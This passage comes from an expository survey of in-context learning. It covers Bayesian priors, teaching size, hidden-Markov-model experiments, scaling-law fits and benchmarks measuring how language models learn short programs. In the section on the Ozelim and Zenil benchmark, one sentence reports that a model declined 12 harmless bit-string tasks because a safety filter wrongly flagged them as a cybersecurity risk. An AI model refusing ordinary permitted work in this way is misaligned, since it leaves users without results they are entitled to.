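Suppose also that the grammar takes 500 rules of 50 bits each, or 25,000 bits, which brings the total to about 280,000 bits. Real vocabularies don't match one to one, and similar spellings such as "adresse" and "address" make many pairs easy to guess. Even if such hints removed nine tenths of the total, 28,000 bits would remain.

Three sentence pairs contain at most 1,800 bits if each of the six sentences has 60 characters and the alphabet has 32, which requires five bits per character. The true figure is much lower because text is predictable. The shortage is even clearer in words. At 12 words per sentence, the three pairs can cover at most 36 of the 20,000 dictionary entries, or less than 0.2%.

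A translation test uses only part of the dictionary, so the fair comparison is with the simplest program in the agreeing set. A test of 100 sentences might use 600 different words. Pairing them correctly would take about 8,600 bits without spelling hints. The demonstrations would supply at most 36 of the pairs, so translating the other words correctly would require information from outside the demonstrations.

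The same three pairs are more than enough for a learner that can already translate. Suppose it gives each French word of a correct translation a probability of 1/4 if the task is translation, and 1/256 if the task is to follow an English sentence with an unrelated French one. Each word then supplies six bits of evidence for translation over the other task, and the 36 French words supply 216 bits, which would be plenty even if translation had a prior weight of 2^(−100). More similar tasks, such as translation into slightly more formal French, would be much harder to rule out.

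A few demonstrations can therefore carry a lot of evidence. Three pairs can carry hundreds of bits for choosing between tasks, but only to a learner that can already predict French words from English ones. As Reynolds and McDonell argued, the pairs select a mapping that the model learned in pretraining, its original training on text, but can't supply the mapping itself. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this "skill recognition" and use "skill learning" only for inferring a function that was absent from pretraining.

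As with the nationality rule, fast learning of translation is mainly evidence of what the model already knew, and reveals little about which kinds of rule it favours.

### How demonstrations add up inside a model

For a Bayesian learner, the log evidence from separate demonstrations adds up. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a kind of addition inside language models too. They studied function vectors, patterns of activity that represent a task. A function vector comes from a particular group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Adding the vector to the model's activity on a prompt without demonstrations tends to make the model perform the task.

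Wang and colleagues isolated the contribution of each demonstration by blocking the final position of the prompt from drawing on the others. This gave them a function vector for each demonstration, and they approximated the whole prompt's function vector as a weighted sum of these. The sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 is a perfect match), and accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. Adding the sum to prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the original vector's effect on accuracy.

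Some demonstrations are more informative than others. In a past-tense task, "put → put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "go → went" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which about two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. In one past-tense experiment, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous, and these three received 61% of the attention that the relevant heads gave to demonstrations. When the researchers cut the connections between demonstrations, that figure fell to 32%, about the three's share of the demonstrations.

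The connections could help by directing attention to better demonstrations or by changing what each demonstration contributes. The researchers tested this by combining the attention pattern from one kind of run with the contents from the other. Better attention usually accounted for more of the improvement, and more consistently, than changes in content, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

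The shift of attention towards unambiguous demonstrations resembles Bayesian updating. But the weights in the sum aren't bits of evidence, and on ordinary tasks these heads favoured recent demonstrations, whereas an ideal learner would ignore their order. The experiments also used simple word-to-word tasks, and addition in one group of heads doesn't rule out more complicated interactions later in the network.

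### Examples chosen by a teacher

A teacher who knows how a learner ranks its hypotheses can choose unusually informative demonstrations. *The teaching size* (Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2019) studies a learner that always returns the shortest program consistent with its examples, breaking ties alphabetically and abandoning programs that run too long. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples, measured in bits, that makes this learner return a program for the intended rule. The size of that set is the rule's teaching size.

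Their experiments used a programming language called P3, which has seven instructions and works on strings of 0s and 1s. One rule moves the first digit of a string to the end. The example 0100 → 1000 isn't enough to teach it, because a shorter program that drops the first digit and always adds a 0 also fits it. Adding 10010 → 00101 rules that program out, and the learner then returns the correct program.

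For most programs that Telle and colleagues examined, the examples took fewer bits than the program. One program has seven instructions, which take 19.7 bits, and follows this rule:

- If the input is empty, print 01.
- If the input begins with 1, print 1.
- If the input begins with 0, change that digit to 1 and print the whole string with another 1 at the end.

Two examples teach the task: an empty input gives 01, and the input 1 gives 1. Together they take only 14 bits in the compact code used for the comparison. Neither example has an input that begins with 0, but the learner still handles such inputs correctly because the shortest program that fits both examples happens to treat them as the teacher intended.

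This kind of saving has a limit. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Conditional Teaching Size*, proved that

description length ≤ teaching size + k,

where k is roughly the length of a program that carries out the learner's procedure. The reason is that the examples and the learner's procedure together are already a description of the rule. If k were 1,000 bits, a rule that needed a million bits to describe would need at least 999,000 bits of examples. The programs in the experiments were only tens of bits long, so k could easily cover the whole difference between them and their examples.

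Teaching with so few bits is consistent with the coin-flip lower bound, because the bound concerns a task's posterior probability, and the learner in these experiments has to pick a program but need not give it most of the probability. For example, the seven-instruction program would have a weight of about 2^(−19.7) under a universal program prior based on P3. Suppose a Bayesian learner also gives a weight of 2^(−5) to the hypothesis that outputs are random, and that under this hypothesis the outputs 01 and 1 have probabilities of 2^(−5) and 2^(−4), in line with their lengths in the compact code. After both examples, the random hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−14), about 50 times that of the program. The program's posterior is then at most 2%, although other programs for the same rule would add to the rule's total. The learner of Telle and colleagues still returns the program, because it considers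 only programs that reproduce the examples exactly and takes the shortest.

Well-chosen inputs can also help a Bayesian learner by making each answer rule out as many rival tasks as possible. They can bring the number of answers it needs close to the minimum but not below it, because that lower bound holds for every list of inputs.

A teacher's choice of examples works best when the learner ranks programs in the same order as the teacher. In P3, printing the first character takes one instruction and copying the whole input takes four, so the smallest example set for "print the first character" is the single example 0 → 0. Most people would probably guess from this example that the rule is to copy the input. *Think Big, Teach Small* (Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, 2021) tested whether examples chosen for the P3 learner also suit GPT-3. For 125 P3 programs, it compared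 the chosen examples with random sets of the same size.

On the simplest programs, GPT-3 scored 33% with chosen examples and 18% with random ones, but this group contained only five programs. In the two middle groups, it scored two or three points higher with chosen examples. On the most complex programs, it did worse with chosen examples, scoring 5% compared with 16% for random ones. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues attribute much of that gap to random sets in which the right answer to a test question appeared repeatedly. Controlling for the most extreme cases reduced the 16% to about 7%.

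An experimenter who picks demonstrations by hand is like this teacher. Their choices can make a model seem to learn faster or slower than it would from random demonstrations, depending on whether the rules that seem simple to the experimenter are also simple under the model's prior.

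## Tests on models whose prior is known

Nobody knows how often each task occurs in a large language model's training text, so nobody can check a prior weight inferred from the model's learning speed. Researchers can make this check with small models by generating the training text themselves. They choose which tasks it contains and how often each occurs, then compare the trained model with an ideal learner whose prior matches those frequencies.

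### Documents from five hidden sources

Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC for experiments of this kind. Its documents come from hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM moves at random between states that a reader can't see, and at each step it produces a token that depends on its current state. Each concept in GINC is an HMM with its own probabilities of moving between states. The training set had 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, and each document came from one of five equally likely concepts. An ideal learner would therefore give each concept a prior weight of 1/5, and its regret on any of them would be at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

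A demonstration in GINC is a short passage from one concept, with its last token as the answer. A prompt contains up to 64 of these passages, all from the same concept, and then an unfinished passage for the model to complete. The proof that learning succeeds despite the unnatural joins between passages requires the concept behind the prompt to be distinguishable from every rival:

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

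Here k is the number of tokens in a demonstration, and KL_j is the average evidence that the jth token provides for the true concept over the rival. The two ε terms are upper bounds on the evidence the learner can lose at the start of a demonstration and at the delimiter, the token that separates it from the next one. Suppose each token provides 0.5 bits on average and the two ε terms add up to 3 bits. Five-token demonstrations then provide 2.5 bits and fail the condition, while eight-token demonstrations provide 4 bits and meet it.

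A rival concept that fails the condition must make predictions close to the true concept's, so the learner can answer well without identifying which concept is true. Xie and colleagues proved an upper bound on the learner's extra error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

The condition doesn't include prior weights. The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, where any positive prior weight is enough, so it doesn't predict how fast a model will learn.

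In the experiments, accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations, as the theory suggests. The mixture of concepts was essential. Models trained on a single concept had flat learning curves, and so did models trained on random text containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the network. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each, transformers scored 60% with 4 layers, 81% with 12 and 85% with 16, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 96%. All of them had trained on data with the same five equally likely concepts. The 4-layer transformer had a higher loss on held-out documents than the other two transformers, but the 12-layer and 16-layer ones had the same loss. An experimenter who inferred prior weights from accuracy alone would get a different answer for each network.

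Two further results show that a single learning curve is only a rough guide to a model's prior. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a version of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable text, a few demonstrations gave lower accuracy than none, though accuracy could recover with more. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar layout of the prompt lowers accuracy at first, so a model could appear to learn a task slowly even if the task had a high prior weight.

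### A formula for the learning curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used GINC to work backwards from learning curves to prior weights. Their formula describes a learner that chooses between the right task and the alternatives. The right task has prior weight ρ⁺ and gives each demonstration a probability of P⁺, while the alternatives have a combined weight of ρ⁻ and give it a probability of P⁻. Each demonstration multiplies the two weights by these probabilities. After n demonstrations, the learner gives the next one a probability of

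p(n) = [ρ⁺ × (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ × (P⁻)^(Kn+1)] ÷ [ρ⁺ × (P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻ × (P⁻)^(Kn)].

The efficiency coefficient K makes each demonstration count as K updates. With K = 1, the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating and reproduces the learning curve of the nationality example. Arora and colleagues added K because a demonstration can contain several tokens and some demonstrations are more informative than others.

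The formula treats all demonstrations of a task as identical, although real ones differ. For five concepts, a full version needs 31 parameters, made up of 25 probabilities (one for each concept's predictions on text from each concept), five prior weights and K. Arora and colleagues reduced this to 16 by replacing the 20 probabilities for mismatched concepts with a single value, P⁻, per concept.

The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on documents from five equally common HMMs. For each number of demonstrations, they recorded the probability each model gave to the correct last token. They then fitted the formula's parameters to these probabilities by least squares, using one set of prior weights for the curves of all five HMMs.

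The fitted prior weights were noisy but roughly uniform, in line with the true weights, and were closer to uniform when the demonstrations were longer. The fitted K generally rose with demonstration length, as it should if longer demonstrations contain more evidence.

Arora and colleagues also compared their formula with three non-Bayesian ones. When they fitted all four to the complete curves, the typical error was about 2.8% of the average probability for the Bayesian formula and 2.7% for the best alternative, a logistic curve. But when fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest more accurately, with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for a power law and 8.1% for the logistic curve.

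Recovering uniform weights is an easy test, however. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter in the formula, so five concepts with similar learning curves will tend to get about 1/5 each even if the formula describes the model's learning poorly. A harder test would use tasks with very different frequencies. Arora and colleagues came closer to this when they continued training on text from only one of the five HMMs. The fitted prior weight did move to that HMM, but the shift came abruptly after a certain amount of training, and larger models needed more training before it happened.

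The range of prior weights was also small. A weight of 1/5 corresponds to 2.3 bits, whereas the argument about language models concerns tasks that might correspond to tens or thousands of bits under a universal program prior.

### Separating a high prior from fast updating

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

log₂(odds after n demonstrations) = log₂(ρ⁺ ÷ ρ⁻) + n × K × log₂(P⁺ ÷ P⁻)

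The first term is the prior, and the second is the number of demonstrations times the evidence from each. A learner can therefore reach even odds after few demonstrations either because it started with a high prior weight or because each demonstration shifts its odds a lot.

Suppose P⁺ is 0.8 and P⁻ is 0.1, so that each demonstration supplies 3K bits. A learner with prior odds of 1 to 4,096 (12 bits) and a K of 0.5 reaches even odds after eight demonstrations. Two different changes would halve that number to four:

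- **Setting A** raises the prior odds to 1 to 64 and leaves K at 0.5, so the learner needs 6 bits and gets 1.5 from each demonstration.
- **Setting B** leaves the prior odds at 1 to 4,096 and raises K to 1, so the learner needs 12 bits and gets 3 from each demonstration.

The formula gives these probabilities for the right answer:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
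| Setting A | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Setting B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

An experimenter who records only how many demonstrations the model needs to reach 0.45 can't tell the settings apart, even though their prior odds differ by a factor of 64. Accurate measurements of the whole curve could separate them, because the curve is steeper in setting B. But the estimate of the prior would still be sensitive to small errors, because the prior in bits is the number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds multiplied by the bits of evidence from each one. For a task with a 40-bit prior, a 10% error in the steepness changes the estimate by 4 bits, or a factor of 16 in the prior odds.

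Averaging over prompts adds a bias. If some prompts contain more informative demonstrations than others, their curves rise at different points, and the average curve is flatter than the individual ones. Fitting the formula to the average curve would then underestimate the evidence per demonstration and overestimate the prior weight.

P⁻ is also hard to observe. A curve that rises to a plateau reveals P⁺, but the experimenter never sees the model answer as if it were certain that the task was something else. The 31-parameter version of the formula fitted the complete curves slightly better than the 16-parameter version. But when it predicted the rest of a curve from the first 5%, its error was 18.2%, nearly four times that of the 16-parameter version. Many combinations of the unobserved probabilities evidently fit the start of a curve about equally well.

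In a strict Bayesian learner, K isn't a free choice, because the probability of the whole demonstration under each task determines how much evidence it supplies. A language model that reacts more strongly than this evidence warrants could learn a task quickly despite giving it a low prior weight. Inferring a high prior weight from fast learning therefore requires an independent estimate of the evidence in each demonstration. An experimenter could also add an instruction that makes the task more probable. If the formula holds and the instruction affects only the prior, the curve should shift left without becoming steeper.

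Arora and colleagues then tested seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on benchmarks that included multiple-choice reasoning. The Bayesian formula's average error was 16.3%, compared with 16.0% for the logistic curve and 16.8% for the power law, and most of the differences between formulas weren't statistically significant. They concluded that the results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, since other formulas fit about as well. The prior weights that the Bayesian formula gives for ordinary language models are therefore uncertain.

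### Models that learn more than their training tasks

In GINC, models failed on concepts outside the training set, as a learner with a prior over a fixed list would. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens as the list gets longer. In its tasks, the input is eight numbers and the answer is a weighted sum of them plus some noise, with different weights for each task. The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, trained a transformer on those tasks alone, and gave it up to 16 demonstrations at a time.

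They compared the transformer with two ideal learners, one whose prior covers only the list of training tasks and one whose prior covers the whole Gaussian distribution. The second predicts by ridge regression, a standard method that fits coefficients to data while keeping them small.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the learner that knew only the list. It did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and it began to learn new tasks. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 and 33,000). Further training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the list-based learner below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though the list-based learner would have had a lower training loss there too.

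Raventós and colleagues checked this with new tasks that lay halfway between two training tasks. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did worse than ridge regression on these, while one trained on 2¹⁵ did equally well. To test whether the transformer was just storing a blurred version of each task because it couldn't store so many precisely, they replaced each task on the ideal learner's list with a small cloud of similar tasks, choosing the cloud size that worked best. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this modified learner.

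Learning speed should differ on the two sides of the threshold. A rough calculation with the experiment's noise level suggests that a learner choosing from a list of 32 tasks usually needs only three or four demonstrations, whereas one that allows for any eight coefficients needs about eight. The first learner is faster because it gives each listed task far more prior weight, but it can't learn tasks outside the list. If a model learned its training tasks quickly but failed on similar ones, that would indicate such a prior.

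The results also show that a model's effective prior can differ from the frequencies in its training data. Above the threshold, the transformer behaved as if it gave weight to tasks that never occurred in training. The new prior was still narrower than a universal program prior, since it covered only weighted sums. When Raventós and colleagues drew the coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian, the transformer approached the ideal learner for that distribution instead.

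Raventós and colleagues call learning above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* replies that whether this learning is Bayesian depends on the assumed prior, since ridge regression is the ideal Bayesian method for the distribution the tasks came from.

The threshold was lower for a smaller transformer, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and it fell with stronger weight decay, which discourages large weights during training. It roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ with 32. This is slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible coefficients, which is exponential. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a language model's training text into tasks and count them, so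 nobody can say whether a language model is above or below such a threshold.

### Why models switch between the two priors

The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each task as a point on a sphere and trains transformers on tasks from a cap around one pole. When the cap extended about 120 degrees or more from the pole, the models could also learn tasks from the opposite side of the sphere. With a smaller cap, they learned only a solution specialised to the training tasks. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees however many coefficients each task had. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds theoretically that a threshold in task diversity remains when the training tasks are unevenly distributed, and that it doesn't depend on the test tasks.

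A model can also acquire a broad prior and later lose it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains this as a competition between the list-based predictor and the general one during training:

log odds of the list-based predictor = γ × N^(1−α) × (its advantage in loss) − (its extra complexity)

N is the number of training steps, and α and γ control how quickly evidence accumulates. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and raising the compressed sizes to a power β. The list-based predictor is more complex because it must store every task, so the general predictor is favored early in training. As N grows, the list-based predictor's better fit can outweigh its complexity. More training tasks make the list longer and delay the switch.

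The formula closely matched transformers' predictions in three kinds of experiment with only α, β and γ to adjust. In regression, one of the three, it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. The formula applies a form of universal program prior to the predictors that training could produce. Training that favours short programs can therefore produce a model whose own prior, at the start of a prompt, covers only a fixed list of tasks.

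The formula also gives reason to doubt that the threshold is permanent. Raventós and colleagues found that small transformers above the threshold kept approaching ridge regression for up to 2 million training steps. But *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that, in an experiment on drawing coloured balls from urns, models moved slowly towards the list-based predictor even with many tasks. It acknowledges that the switch might never happen if the list is so long that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

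In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. They found evidence for two thresholds in the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformers went straight to identifying which chain they were reading. With more, they first learned to estimate any chain's probabilities from the sequence itself, and later switched to identifying the chain. The delay before the switch grew so steeply with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues estimate it would become infinite at the second threshold, about 7,000.

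They attribute the first threshold to a race between a general circuit and a memorising circuit, where a circuit is a group of components that carry out a computation together. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the growth of the general circuit, and rose about tenfold when they helped the memorising circuit by supplying the identity of the chain in use. They attribute the second threshold to limited capacity, because above it the transformers can't reliably store and retrieve the chains. A model's effective prior can therefore depend on which circuit formed first.

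Training on more tasks usually leaves less data for each one, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two effects. When the researchers held data per task constant, models kept retrieving known tasks even as the number of tasks grew. They conclude that the drop in data per task drives the switch away from retrieval, and that wider networks switch at higher task diversity.

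Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, emphasise the statistics of the training tasks instead. They analysed kernel regression, which predicts answers using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, on the same regression problem as Raventós and colleagues. As the training data grows, this method first learns the simplest parts of the list-based solution, which depend mainly on the average and spread of the training tasks. Together these parts approximate ridge regression, so on this account the broad prior is an incomplete version of the narrow one. The method later learns the finer details, which depend on how the particular list departs from a Gaussian distribution, and these harm performance on new tasks.

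A short list of tasks could produce a broad prior if the tasks are well spread. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks with three coefficients each, so that the tasks averaged to zero and varied equally in every direction. A network with fixed features learned new tasks almost perfectly and still hadn't memorised the four after a billion training samples. They then trained transformers on several lists of 256 tasks. The lists differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. Transformers trained on ordinary random lists memorised them during training. Cutting the excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual level delayed memorisation, and transformers trained on lists with no excess kurtosis continued to learn new tasks throughout training.

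These explanations are partly compatible, since the amount of data, the network's capacity and the statistics of the list all affect how soon memorising it becomes worthwhile. But they conflict over whether the number of tasks matters in itself. The experiments with constant data per task and with specially chosen lists suggest that it doesn't.

The term "memorising" can also mislead. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies documents drawn from a mixture of topics and points out that the specialised predictor stores the topics rather than the individual documents, so it can handle new documents on known topics. Similarly, a language model with a prior over a fixed list of tasks could answer questions that appear nowhere in its training text. New questions alone therefore don't test whether its prior extends to new tasks.

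## Learning tasks generated by short programs and random functions

If language models' priors favour tasks because they are familiar to people rather than because they have short programs, the models should be slow to learn tasks that have short programs but look strange to people. Researchers can generate such tasks by listing every short program in an artificial language or by drawing functions from a random process. They then know each task's description length or probability, so they can compare a model with a learner whose prior is known. The exact tasks are also unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

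*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives the classical baseline for such comparisons, roughly L × log A labelled examples to learn a program of L symbols from an alphabet of size A.

Program length and familiarity are hard to separate, however, because many short programs do things that people also find simple, such as printing the first character of a word. A model that does worse on longer programs could have a prior that favours short programs or one that favours familiar tasks. Unfamiliar tasks with short programs, and familiar tasks with long ones, give better evidence of which it is.

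### Short programs in an unfamiliar language

Jaimovitch-López and colleagues used P3, the seven-instruction language from the research on teaching size, to measure how GPT-3's accuracy depends on program length and the number of examples. A P3 program works on a tape where each cell contains 0, 1 or a dot, and dots mark the blank cells around the input. The instruction "o" prints the current cell, and "+" changes a 0 in that cell to 1, a 1 to a dot, or a dot to 0. Other instructions reverse those changes, move along the tape or form loops.

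One of the tasks has the program "o+oo". If the input begins with 0, the program prints 0, changes the cell to 1 and prints 1 twice, which gives 011. If the input begins with 1, the program prints 1 and then two dots. The dots don't count as part of the answer, so the answer is 1. An empty input gives 00.

The minimal example set for this task is the single example 0 → 011. From that example, a learner that picks the shortest P3 program will correctly answer 1 for the input 100, although it has seen no input that begins with 1, because a program that always prints 011 would be longer. A person would more likely guess that the answer is always 011. This incorrect rule still gives the right answer to three of the five test questions, so moderate accuracy can come from a cruder rule. The next two examples, 10 → 1 and 001 → 011, rule it out. The last three examples all have inputs beginning with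 0 and add much less information.

The program's four instructions take 4 × log₂ 7, or 11.2 bits. Each three-digit answer supplies at least three bits of evidence for the program over random digits, and the one-digit answer supplies at least one, so the six examples supply at least 16 bits. After seeing all six, a Bayesian learner with a prior based on P3 would therefore prefer the program to random digits, so the larger example sets are a fairer test than the minimal one.

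The largest GPT-3 model scored as follows on 300 P3 programs:

| Examples | 1–2 instructions | 3–4 instructions | 5–6 instructions | 7–8 instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal set | 37% | 20% | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Two more | 47% | 39% | 19% | 19% | 31% |
| Five more | 75% | 47% | 30% | 22% | 43% |

A learner that picks the shortest P3 program that fits the examples would get everything right with the minimal sets, because the teacher chose those sets for such a learner. GPT-3's 18% accuracy shows that it ranks rules differently. Its accuracy still fell as programs got longer, as we would expect if it preferred short programs. But a preference for familiar rules would produce much the same decline, since few people would think of the rules that most eight-instruction programs follow.

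A loop lets a short program describe a long calculation, so a program with loops can be simple in one sense but not the other. GPT-3 did better on programs without loops, especially when it had all the extra examples. This could mean that its prior gives less weight to loops than P3 does. It could also mean that GPT-3 identified some of the rules with loops but couldn't carry them out, since it had to answer without intermediate working.

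Jaimovitch-López and colleagues also compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 30 human volunteers and two program-search systems on eight programs, one of each length from one to eight instructions. The largest GPT-3 model had the highest average accuracy at every number of examples. Louise, a system that learns rules in the logic language Prolog, came second, followed by the volunteers and GPT-2, which roughly tied. MagicHaskeller, which searches exhaustively through Haskell programs and strongly prefers short ones, came last. Its limited abilities may explain its poor score, but the result also illustrates that a preference for short programs in one language doesn't guarantee fast learning of short programs in another.

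The volunteers' accuracy also generally fell as the programs got longer, and their correct explanations of the rules became rarer and longer. GPT-3 succeeded and failed on much the same questions as the volunteers, more so than most of the other systems. These results are evidence that GPT-3 prefers simpler rules, but people share that preference, so the results can't distinguish a prior over short programs from a prior over rules that people find natural. Larger versions of GPT-3 weren't consistently better, although the largest had an advantage on the simplest programs with the fewest examples.

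### Newer models and an exact Bayesian learner

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models and calculated what a Bayesian learner would predict. Ozelim and Zenil enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a language called F. Its five instructions move left or right along a tape of bits, flip a bit, and begin or end a loop. The learner's prior gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so it is a small, computable version of the universal program prior. The learner averages the predictions of all the programs that fit the examples, using these weights.

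The main test had 120 tasks, each generated by a hidden program of at most six instructions, or about 20 bits. Models saw up to eight examples and predicted the output for a new input. The exact learner was right 98% of the time after four examples and always right after five. It was this fast because an output usually contains several bits, and because Ozelim and Zenil chose tasks that it could learn from the examples. The language models averaged 62% accuracy after eight examples. On the tasks it solved, the typical model needed about two and a half times as many examples as the exact learner.

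That average includes many small models, some of them heavily compressed, and the best models scored much higher. GPT-4o, from May 2024, and Grok 4.5 both reached 92%. After eight examples, Claude Fable 5 answered 108 of the 120 questions and got 99% of them right. It declined the other 12 because a safety filter wrongly flagged strings of bits as a cybersecurity risk. On the same 108 questions, GPT-4o scored 95% and GPT-5.6 scored 91%. A strong model can therefore learn nearly all of these tasks from eight examples, even though Ozelim and Zenil ran the leading models with step-by-step reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. But the exact learner needed only about half as many examples, so these scores don't show that the models learned as fast as it did.

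The pattern of errors is more informative about the models' priors. If the models shared F's prior, they should have done better on tasks for which the exact learner needed fewer examples. They averaged 69% on tasks that the exact learner solved with no examples, 53% on tasks that it solved with one, and 53–58% on tasks that took it more. Program length, the prior weight of the right answer and the number of examples the exact learner needed together explained only 13% of the variation in difficulty between tasks.

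Ozelim and Zenil found that a better guide to difficulty was how easily a model could copy the answer. Average accuracy was 68% when the right answer was the most common output among the examples, and 59% otherwise. On the six tasks whose answer never appeared among the examples, it was 42%. Copies of an earlier output made up 41% of all wrong answers, and 70% of those given after eight examples. Only 2.8% of wrong answers matched the exact learner's most probable answer, so the models' errors didn't come from choosing rules with shorter F programs.

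One would expect a prior learned from text to produce a habit of copying, because text often repeats words and phrases. These results therefore favour familiarity over program length, at least when length is measured in F.

Another check used pairs of tasks that were identical except that every 0 and 1 was swapped. Ozelim and Zenil adjusted the exact learner's prior so that it treats both versions alike. A model that did the same would always give the swapped answer to the swapped question, but the median model did so only 52% of the time. Its guesses depended on which symbol had which role, even though the rule was the same.

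The prompt told the models that one fixed hidden program had produced the examples, but not that the program was written in F or that shorter programs were more likely. This suits a study of the models' own priors. It also means that a model that departs from F's prior may still match another universal program prior, since description lengths depend on the language. Ozelim and Zenil haven't yet tested whether describing F in the prompt would help.

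In a second test, models predicted a program's output one symbol at a time, including the point where it ended. The models' total log loss exceeded ten bits on 87% of the outputs, which for a Bayesian learner would mean a prior weight below about 1 in 1,000 on the true output. These high losses are weak evidence about whether a model favours short programs, because the exact learner also did badly. It lost 2.65 bits per symbol, or about 17 bits for an output of average length. Guessing uniformly among 0, 1 and "end" would have given a loss of only 1.59 bits per symbol. The exact learner's losses were high because Ozelim and Zenil included equal numbers of outputs of each length from three to eight bits, whereas under its prior many outputs end sooner.

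### Predicting the output of random programs

A network can also acquire something like a universal program prior through training. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on the outputs of random programs written in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. They proved that a network with enough capacity and data, if trained successfully, would converge to the predictions of Solomonoff's learner, within the limits they set on program length and running time.

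They couldn't calculate those ideal predictions, so they compared the networks with an upper limit on the ideal learner's loss. They derived this limit from the length of the program that generated each sequence, after deleting redundant instructions. Every network's loss was below this limit, even though the networks never saw the programs. This is possible because the limit is based on only one of the many programs that can print each sequence. The networks' loss rose with program length, as it would for a learner that favours short programs.

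Transformers trained in this way also did slightly better than chance on 15 human-designed tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a universal machine needn't give human tasks a high probability, whereas people write the text that language models learn from.

A small, informal experiment in 2025 tested whether, conversely, models trained on human text can predict the outputs of random programs. The experimenter sampled 10,000 binary sequences with an adapted version of the generator that Grau-Moya and colleagues had released, and gave them as comma-separated digits to GPT-2 models of several sizes. The experimenter then rescaled the models' probabilities for 0 and 1 to add up to one. For comparison, the experimenter trained a transformer on such sequences for 52,000 steps, about a tenth as long as in the original research, and fitted statistical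 models that predict each bit from the few bits before it.

The specially trained transformer had the lowest total loss, but not by much. Every GPT-2 model easily beat the statistical models. Larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences.

GPT-2 had no special training for this task, so its success suggests that learning from text produces a prior that suits simple programs fairly well. But GPT-2 may have succeeded partly or entirely because the sequences were familiar. Most random programs do little of interest, which is why Grau-Moya and colleagues changed their sampling method to produce 137 times as many "interesting" ones. Constant and repeating sequences are probably common among the outputs, and they are also common in text. We can't tell from a total over all sequences how GPT-2 did on the simple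 but unfamiliar ones, so the experiment doesn't separate a preference for simplicity from a preference for familiarity.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested 26 versions of more recent open models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They defined a class of 177,591 programs and gave each a description length in bits. Repeating one digit forever takes 3.58 bits, and alternating 0 and 1 takes 6.17. A rule that derives each digit from the one before it takes 9.34 bits, and a rule that uses the previous two takes 20.43.

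They compared the models with a simple predictor that estimates each digit's probability from how often it has occurred so far. A Bayesian mixture that gives this predictor a weight of 0.1 can never lose more than log₂ 10 (3.32) bits relative to it. All 26 models exceeded that limit on their worst sequence of 24 digits. The smallest excess loss was 4.5 bits, the median was 36.5 and the largest was 128.

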